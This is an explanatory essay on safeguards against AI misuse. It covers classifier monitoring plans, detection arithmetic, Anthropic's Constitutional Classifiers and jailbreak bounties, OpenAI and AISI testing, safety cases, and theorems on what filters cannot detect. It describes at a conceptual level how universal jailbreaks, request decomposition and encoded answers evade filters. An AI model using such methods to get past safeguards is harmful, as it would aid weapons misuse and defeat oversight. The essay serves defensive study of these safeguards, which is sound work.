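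In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that classifiers could monitor customers for misuse even if attackers could often fool them. His main example is a small group of people who want to build a biological weapon but are not leading experts and keep getting stuck. A language model gives them the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, over hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. The provider can miss most of these queries and still stop the group if it notices them once, early enough.

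Under Greenblatt's plan, the provider leaves virology and synthetic biology out of the main model's training data and checks that the model is weak in these subjects. Customers who need them use a separate biology model, which might cost five times as much. They must show a passport or pass a similar identity check, which makes it hard for a banned customer to return and easier for the police to find a criminal. The provider trains the biology model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but it only needs to resist jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 2 did at the time.

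A varied set of classifiers then scores the queries and answers. Some could be built on a weaker model and others on one as capable as the biology model. One might be given only the query, another only the answer, and others a paraphrase or a copy with random parts missing. The variety is meant to keep them from all failing on the same input, but a classifier given less of the text, while harder to attack, is worse at recognising ordinary misuse. The classifiers also check for attempted jailbreaks, so failed attempts provide evidence against an attacker too.

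Biology experts read the highest-scoring queries, perhaps 1% of the total, along with a few chosen at random. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer permanently and refers the case to the FBI. It may also temporarily ban the customer's close associates. An attempted jailbreak leads to a permanent ban and possibly a lawsuit. This seems harsh on a student who was only curious, and some legitimate customers would presumably move to a competitor with looser rules.

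The provider could also refuse more queries than people have time to read, for example by refusing the most suspicious 2% and having experts audit the top 0.2%. But Greenblatt notes that refusals let customers experiment to see which queries get through.

Before relying on the system, the provider would test it with several red teams, each including experts in biology and in language models. The teams would know the general design but not necessarily its details. The system would pass if a team couldn't submit a moderate number of varied bioterrorism queries, say 50, without a very high chance of getting caught. Customers who can train the model further would need other arrangements, since they could teach it things the classifiers don't recognize. Greenblatt suggests perhaps allowing further training only under large corporate contracts.

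### The arithmetic of repeated detection

Suppose the experts can read only 0.1% of queries to the biology model. Nearly all queries are harmless, so this is also the classifiers' false-positive rate. Suppose too that, at this threshold, the classifiers flag a competent attacker's harmful query only 5% of the time. As a detection rate for single queries this is terrible. But an attacker who needs n queries has to get every one of them past the classifiers. If each has a chance d of detection, then:

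chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − d)^n

With d = 0.05 and n = 100, the chance of catching an attacker is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The provider would catch half of all attackers by their fourteenth query. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives monitoring the similar goal of noticing attackers and responding before they can cause severe harm.

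The result depends heavily on how many queries the attacker needs:

| Detection rate per query | 1 query | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |

Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might help mainly by giving an occasional brilliant answer, in which case 1 to 30 queries could be dangerous. He doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much, but says the disagreement may depend on this point. To catch 99% of attackers who need ten queries, the classifiers would have to detect 37% of harmful queries. For attackers who need only one, they would have to detect 99%, because there are no repeated queries to catch. Attackers will presumably need fewer queries to get the same help from more capable models.

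The formula also treats an attacker as caught once a query is flagged, but someone still has to read that query. An attacker who sends 100 queries in an afternoon will have finished before a weekly audit begins. Greenblatt proposes suspending accounts that have many queries waiting for review.

A 0.6% chance of escape adds up if enough people try. Among 200 independent attackers, the expected number of escapes is about 1.2, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. Greenblatt raises this objection himself and answers it with a rule: if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the provider's models, the provider must either shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human review. The cases would also show how well the safeguards had worked.

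This is a good answer if attackers arrive one after another, because the chance that any of them escapes before the provider has caught four is then only about 2.3%. If all 200 start in the same week, the rule may come too late.

### When one technique works every time

The 99.4% figure depends on the outcomes being independent, which they aren't if one jailbreak keeps working. If an attacker has a technique that cuts detection to 0.1% on every query, the chance of catching them over 100 queries falls from 99.4% to about 9.5%. The classifiers also flag 0.1% of harmless queries, so against this attacker they are no better than picking queries at random. The rule about FBI investigations won't help much, because it counts only people the provider has caught.

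A provider might not notice the problem in its average detection rate. If one attacker in ten has this technique, the average falls only from 5% to about 4.5% per query. But nearly 1 in 10 attackers would complete 100 queries undetected, compared with about 1 in 100 if every attacker faced that average. Most of those undetected would be the attackers with the technique. To know how much protection it has, the provider needs to know how detection varies between attackers.

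Greenblatt says the plan fails if someone can jailbreak the biology model and also consistently get past the monitoring. He hopes the variety of classifiers will make this very difficult. Research on images gives some reason to doubt this. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three defences that each combined several weaker ones, and found them hardly stronger than their best single component against an adaptive attacker. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.6 also suggest that its prompt and answer checks tend to miss the same cases.

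But the attackers in the image study knew everything about the defence, while the attackers Greenblatt considers risk a ban and a criminal investigation whenever they experiment on the real service. They could practise on an imitation built from open-weight models, and his red teams may do the same, though attacks that work on the imitation may fail on the real system. Testing is therefore needed to find out how independent the classifiers' failures are, and the 5% in the calculation is only an illustration.

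The following year, researchers from Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, proposed a different measure, the time that safeguards add to an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards much like Greenblatt's, with classifiers, identity checks and bans. A red team works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes to get useful answers. Banning members during the test would interrupt the search for weaknesses, so the developer instead adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity check.

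These times go into a model of what a novice could achieve. Suppose a novice would make Q requests a day if there were no safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days. The novice's chance of success, p, is then the same as without safeguards, but comes later:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

For example, a novice who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20 with an unguarded model. Many people would give up before then. The developer combines this delay with estimates of how long people are willing to persist, how many try each year, and how much damage a success would do.

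This method better accounts for universal jailbreaks, which work on every request. If a red-teamer spends weeks finding one and then gets all the answers in a day, the recorded times include both. Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak appeared after the model's release. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would therefore act in time.

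The three-month figure is as uncertain as the numbers it is based on. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse, which is doubtful if the jailbreak becomes public and attracts attention. Clymer and colleagues recognise that their argument is hard to make for kinds of harm that take few requests or only a few days.

### Why cybercrime needs a different plan

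Greenblatt treats cybercrime separately because thousands or tens of thousands of hackers already work in it. Unless a model is far better than these hackers, it does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. One hacker who escapes detection then does limited damage, so the provider can aim to limit the total. Greenblatt suggests that keeping total damage below $100 million might only require holding harmful queries under 100,000, or $1,000 of damage per query.

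| | Bioterrorism | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries that would be unacceptable | Hundreds | Perhaps 100,000 |
| Where customers get access | A separate biology service | The main service |
| Identity check | Passport or similar | Ideally some check, but perhaps none at first |
| Share of queries that people read | 0.1% to 1% | Perhaps 0.01% |
| Aim | Catch each attacker in time | Limit total damage |

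A provider can't easily remove hacking skills from its main model, since programmers need much of the same knowledge. It therefore has to monitor all users at low cost, using a cascade that sends suspicious inputs and a random sample of the rest to more expensive checks. Even a classifier that detects only 0.1% of harmful queries would almost certainly flag a hacker who sends 10,000 of them, if its failures were independent. But without an identity check, the hacker could return under another name.

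Greenblatt accepts this weakness as long as the damage stays tolerable. The provider would estimate the total number of criminal queries and the harm they do, and start requiring identity checks if the estimate rose too high. That estimate would be hard to make because it has to include queries the classifiers missed and damage that victims may never trace to an AI model. The approach also depends on models not becoming vastly better hackers than people. If they did, one customer with a few good answers could do far more than $1,000 of damage per query.

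Monitoring the main service also means employees read some ordinary customers' text. Greenblatt would remove some identifying details, but he thinks people should learn not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, much as they don't expect it in emails to contractors.

### Reading intent from a request

When a text doesn't show its writer's intent, human auditors can't detect that intent any better than a classifier can. In a short LessWrong forum post, *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable*, lemonhope (2023) notes, for example, that code for checking a firewall is the same whoever owns the firewall, and concludes that nobody can tell whether a query, taken alone, is malicious.

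This is overstated for some requests, such as one for detailed instructions to make a nerve agent. But it weakens the repeated-detection argument, because a flagged query leads to a ban only if the person who reads it can see that something is wrong. Suppose 90 of an attacker's 100 queries look like ordinary laboratory questions. The experts would clear those 90 even if the classifiers flagged them. Only the other ten could lead to a ban, so if each query has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of catching the attacker drops from 99.4% to 40%.

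Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a broader version of the objection. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that some safeguards belong in the system around a model but argues that others make sense in the model itself. Greenblatt's plan uses both kinds of safeguard. Removing virology from the main model works whatever a customer intends, but the biology model has to keep that knowledge, so there the provider depends on what it can learn about the customer.

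lemonhope also looks to context for an answer. Duct tape, zip ties, prepaid phones and very large sacks are all ordinary purchases, but a shopkeeper might worry about someone who bought them together. If the customer bought them on different days, the shop would need to recognise the customer, keep records and be willing to make the connection. It also helps to know the larger task, since the purpose of a whole app is easier to guess than the purpose of one line of code. lemonhope admits that an AI that knew who its users were and why they were asking would be a "privacy nightmare".

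Greenblatt's classifiers would have some of this context, because they might see a customer's earlier queries, background and stated reason for wanting access. The Cambridge design collected patterns of use for a similar purpose. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that requests that each look harmless can together provide serious help, and that monitoring a user's requests as a series is a promising defence. But this context might not distinguish a virologist who works on vaccines from one who plans an attack, since both might have valid passports, a university job and years of similar questions.

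## Constitutional Classifiers: guarding a model against weapons requests

If a provider has decided to withhold some information from nearly everyone, its classifier doesn't have to work out why a customer wants it. Anthropic took this approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a pair of classifiers that block detailed help with such weapons, whatever reason the customer gives.

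The main goal of Constitutional Classifiers was to stop universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so they would need a model that answers reliably. They would also need detailed help with most of the many steps in a weapons project. A universal jailbreak provides both, but a jailbreak that stops working after one good answer does not. Greenblatt's plan relied on much the same reasoning, and both approaches have trouble with an attacker who needs only one answer.

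### From written rules to training examples

The constitution lists in plain English which categories of content are allowed and which are forbidden. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifiers could learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious and would block far more harmless requests.

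Anthropic then turns these rules into training data. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests in every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. The company pays contractors for ordinary harmless text, so it doesn't need to train on its customers' conversations.

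This method suits weapons misuse because real examples are scarce. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a category to the constitution and generate new data for it. But real attackers may do things the generated data doesn't cover, so people also need to test the classifiers.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic has trained further to judge requests. The output classifier has a harder job because it must judge an answer before the main model finishes writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

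Each training answer has T tokens and a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let p_k be the score after the first k tokens. Training adjusts the classifier to make this total as small as possible:

[ error(y, p₁) + error(y, p₂) + … + error(y, p_T) ] + λ × (error in predicting the next token)

The error at each step is −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so a confident wrong score produces a large error. The last term keeps the classifier from drifting too far from an ordinary language model, and λ sets the weight of that term.

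A harmful answer may begin with harmless text. If 5% of the training answers with a certain opening are harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.05, and the score should rise only when harmful details start to appear.

The system can't unstop an answer, so one high score settles the matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after four tokens would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The answer stops at the third token, and the 0.3 never counts. To match this, Sharma and colleagues end up training on the highest score so far, which here would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. They don't start that way, because only the highest-scoring token would then teach the classifier anything, and training can become unstable. Instead they move gradually from one to the other:

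p_k = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Thousands of hours against a prototype

The first big test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. The participants knew how the system was built. Each received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten.

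An automated grader scored each answer against a checklist of facts that an unguarded model usually gave, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

Anthropic estimates from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak the guarded model, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, although nine had answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's to count, no report had more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several jailbreaks.

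One report had seemed to answer everything, but investigators traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker would still have received the extra text. Cunningham and colleagues later found that bugs can serve as effective jailbreaks, so they counted reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

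The prototype was also much too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A classifier that refuses so much should be hard to get past, so the test is better evidence of whether strong protection is possible than of whether customers would tolerate it.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

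| Safeguards | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first row is low because many participants changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unguarded model no longer gave the forbidden answer. Safety training added little. Nearly all the remaining protection came from the classifiers, though the comparison somewhat overstates their effect because participants wrote these prompts while the prototype was blocking them.

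Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of what these results would mean for someone trying to build a weapon. A project has N steps, and at each one the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one. If partial answers were never good enough, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, which seems right, because the steps aren't independent. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with four successful reports for the hardest and more than thirty for the easiest, so the classifiers would give much less protection against a project made up of easy questions.

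### A version that customers could tolerate

To make the system practical, Anthropic built new classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of allowed content and adjusted the thresholds. This version covered chemical weapons. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 synthetic attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude with safety training alone, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers also stopped over 95% of a separate set of attacks that used techniques missing from the training data.

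At a success rate of 4.4%, someone who tried 50 of these attacks on one question would still have about a 90% chance of getting an answer, if each attempt were independent. They would also have triggered the classifiers dozens of times, giving a provider that monitors accounts good reason to look at theirs. No single attack technique got the model to answer all ten test questions.

The classifiers added 23.7% to compute use and refused an additional 0.38% of conversations. That increase was 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 38,000 more refusals a day. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

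In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited anyone to attack it, later adding cash prizes. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order, and an automated grader told them immediately whether each answer had passed. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was nearly universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

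The grader gave attackers an advantage, since a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them as soon as it saw a successful attack. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with any claim that universal jailbreaks had become impossible. It showed that finding one took skilled people a lot of work, and Anthropic's later arguments depend on how much work it takes.

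### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues found further weaknesses in the separate input and output classifiers and replaced them with an exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used more compute, so they put a smaller one in front of it as the first stage of a cascade.

The first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. If it uses 1 unit per conversation, the second uses 3, but only about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. The average is therefore 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. To save much more, Anthropic had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, which it did with a probe that needs almost none. With 5.5% of traffic going on to the second stage, the average falls to about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. This is an eightfold reduction, which matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

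For conversations that reach the second stage, the final score combines the probe (55%) and the text-reading classifier (45%). These are the results for all four systems, with a serious failure defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Added compute, relative to the old system | Production traffic refused | Serious failures in red-teaming |
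|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% compute in total. This is the clearest improvement over the first generation. It matters for safety as well as cost, because a provider is more likely to run a safeguard on everything if it adds little compute.

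The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from that small sample of conversations in early 2025, and when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rate of either system developed in between.

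### Is the new design harder to fool?

The exchange classifier's lower rate of serious failures rests on small numbers. The two systems together had 15 failures in 921,000 queries, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of those queries. If both were equally easy to fool, it should have had about 3.7 of the failures, and it had 2. The chance of 2 or fewer is:

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

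So chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the new system's favour about one time in four.

The three newer systems, which all read the whole exchange, had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If the old and new systems were equally robust, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 22, which is better evidence. But the calculation treats every query as an independent trial, and one talented person may have found several of the failures. Anthropic also changed the questions, the bounty rules and the guarded model between tests.

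The times also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat. Four of the 13 failures in the old system were universal jailbreaks, meaning that they got answers to all eight questions in at least half the usual detail, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. The exchange classifier had one such failure, which took 100 hours to find. The final system had none in about 1,700 hours of testing. I expect that reading the question along with the answer helps, but nobody has measured well how much.

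### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI introduced a cascade for biology in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who draw on the company's system cards from that year, its first stage is a "fast, topical classifier" that decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second model that uses more compute judges whether it is harmful. Anthropic's first stage checks for harm instead.

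OpenAI's first stage only has to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising harmful intent, so it can be simple and still miss little. But it also sends every student's question about cell division to the second stage.

Biology remains one of OpenAI's main concerns. The company treated GPT-5.6 as having High capability in biological and chemical risk under its risk framework. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, as well as threat models for biological and chemical misuse.

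An outside test of the same model shows why a company might want classifiers that work independently of the model's own refusals. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the biology classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them in the same situation. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so customers would have been protected even if nobody had noticed the problem. But testing only the complete system would not have revealed that the model itself rarely refused.

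### How long it takes an expert

Failures per thousand queries are hard to compare between companies, because some attackers send many more queries than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much work, and required a new jailbreak.

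AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but protection varied greatly between companies and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an example in which jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company's investment in safeguards seems to matter much more than how capable its model is. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

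The seven hours can't be ranked against the 27 or 100 hours that Anthropic's red-teamers reported, because AISI doesn't name its two systems and its testers may have had more experience or more help. When AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policies and the written reasoning of its monitor models. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that they could test parts of the system separately. A criminal would have none of this help and could lose their account at any time.

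On the other hand, only one person has to find a jailbreak and share it. Others can then use it within minutes, until the provider fixes it.

### From hours to a claim about risk

Seven hours means little without an explanation of what it prevents, which a safety case is meant to provide. UK AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The developer starts with a claim about risk, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

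Clymer and colleagues' version uses the expert's time to estimate the delay to a novice's project. A seven-hour delay would be trivial, but if a novice needed 40 times as long, the delay would be 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and many would give up. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts but gives no figure. The conclusion therefore depends more on the ratio of novice to expert time, which AISI didn't measure, than on the expert time.

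Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues in a similar way about the company's own classifiers, mostly in words. Its argument has five steps:

1. A novice who wants to build a weapon needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.
2. To get them from a guarded model, the novice needs a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the answers much worse.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
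4. If one becomes public, Anthropic will notice and can often fix it within 1 to 10 days.
5. Public jailbreaks of this kind will therefore be available on at most about one day in every five to ten.

The first step is based on consultations with outside experts. Anthropic admits that a novice might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but considers this less likely and leaves it out of the main analysis.

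For the third step, Anthropic relies largely on the public challenge. The four people who answered all eight questions took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, but that average leaves out everyone who failed. The 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total, or roughly 925 for each person who finished. Anthropic calculates that its permanent bounty, which pays up to $26,000, is worth $520 an hour to someone who needs 50 hours. At 925 hours per success, the expected pay is about $28 an hour, which is less likely to attract the best attackers.

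The classifiers that Anthropic put into service are smaller than the ones in the challenge and have a lower target for false positives. They blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks that Anthropic had saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the heavily tested prototype, but those attackers had been trying to beat an older system.

The fourth step has the best experimental support. Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, though releasing it could take days. False positives on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so some of these quick repairs cause the classifier to wrongly flag more questions from biologists.

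Anthropic gives no calculation for the fifth step, but a simple one shows what it requires. If a public jailbreak lasts L days on average, and G days pass between one repair and the next public jailbreak, then:

share of days with a working jailbreak = L / (G + L)

With L = 5, a share of one in ten requires a gap of 45 days, and one in five requires a gap of 20 days. With L = 10, the gaps double. The public challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people spent 1,000 hours a month searching, a new one would appear roughly every four months, which would comfortably support Anthropic's estimate. But because this rate is based on a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 660 hours, or one every three weeks. At that rate, the estimate would hold only if Anthropic made repairs in about five days or less.

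Finding universal jailbreaks may also take people less time than it used to. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic expects the available jailbreaks to be of limited use because they often make a model's answers worse. In one trial, 24 people with no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

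Some jailbreaks may not make a model's answers much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another left it at 49%. But AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. If so, lost accuracy is a poor defense against skilled attackers.

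Even a jailbreak that works on one day in ten could be enough for a patient novice, who could save up questions for the six or so days it would work during a two-month project. The novice would still have to return with new questions when something went wrong in the laboratory, so the protection from blocking the jailbreak on other days depends heavily on Anthropic's assumption that novices need continuing help. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on stored conversations, which might identify the account between visits.

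## Theorems on what a filter cannot detect

In its safety argument, Anthropic accepts that people will keep finding jailbreaks and aims to make each one slow to find and quick to fix. Several theorems give reason to doubt that a better classifier could end jailbreaks altogether, though each rests on assumptions that a real service may not meet.

### Noticing an attack without understanding it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier, even after Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture.

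In Tramèr's theorem, a detector is a classifier that may reject a picture instead of labelling it. It is robust on a picture x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so to be robust it has to label every altered version correctly. Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector robust up to ε can turn it into a classifier robust up to ε/2.

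The new classifier first runs the detector and returns the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

A simple example with pictures as points on a line shows why this works. The original is at 10 and ε = 4. An attacker moves the picture by 2, to 12, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 10 to 14 for a picture the detector accepts. It will find one, because the detector accepts the original at 10. It may find another accepted picture first, but everything from 10 to 14 lies within 4 of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The argument works for any measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

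Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

With a neural network, the search would cover far too many pictures to be feasible. Tramèr argues that the theorem is useful anyway. Nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by using more computation when they run, and a shortage of training data seems to be what limits them. The construction needs no more data than the detector did. A surprising claim about a detector therefore deserves as much suspicion as the matching claim about a classifier.

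Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector of altered photographs supposedly handled 75% of pictures correctly at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. Where researchers had proved their figures mathematically, the results for the two tasks matched well. A classifier reached 39% accuracy at one distance, and a detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

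A provider might similarly hope to spot jailbreaks by their odd wording, without working out what the customer wants. Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires a distance within which the right label stays the same, and rewordings of a request have no such distance. A provider can still borrow the theorem's reasoning and ask what else would have to be true if a simple detector worked as well as its designer reports.

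### Judging a text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for instance with a refusal. Some rules concern only form, such as a ban on listed words, but a misuse classifier has to apply rules about meaning, such as a ban on working malware.

For computer code, this leads to an old result called Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

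No checker can always tell whether a program would ever erase a disk. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any harmless calculation ever ends, by adding an instruction to erase the disk when the calculation ends and then checking the combined program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether a program ends for every program. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

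Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers have limited memory and that providers limit the length of texts, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. They point to malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard too. But antivirus software is useful even though it misjudges some programs, and a provider can refuse code that it can't assess. The theorem also has little bearing on weapons instructions, which a chemist can judge by reading.

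Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove another result that does hold for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer and that the customer may know how to reverse it. The filter sees only the transformed answer and must block anything that could carry forbidden content to that customer. Any permitted text could then be a transformed version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

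That standard is very strict. A bread recipe could in theory stand for something else, but a provider would sensibly treat it as a bread recipe. The result also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a perfect judge of single texts could miss misuse that a customer spreads over several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as a combination of permitted parts:

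w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here S is the knowledge of how the parts fit together. If the customer has that knowledge and asks for each part in a separate conversation, the filter receives only the parts. Ransomware encrypts files, for example, but so does ordinary backup software. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, several robots that may not harm people poison someone through the same loophole, because each robot does only something that seems innocent.

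In the worst case, a filter that allows even two different answers could leak any text, because each answer can carry one bit of information. But a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 answers, and a provider that keeps any record of its customers' activity should notice such an account.

Larger parts would need fewer requests, but then the customer has to know more. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the attack, because someone who can assemble a text from single letters already has the text. The method should therefore help an expert who wants to save time more than a novice who doesn't know what to ask for. A novice could also ask the model for the overall plan, but that is probably the request a classifier is most likely to recognise.

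Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem, use access controls, and monitor users. They also consider letting customers send only requests that fit approved templates. A provider could then, in principle, check every combination of request and answer in advance, but the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

### When the model can compute more than the filter

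A misuse classifier normally uses much less computation than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can be enough to defeat the classifier.

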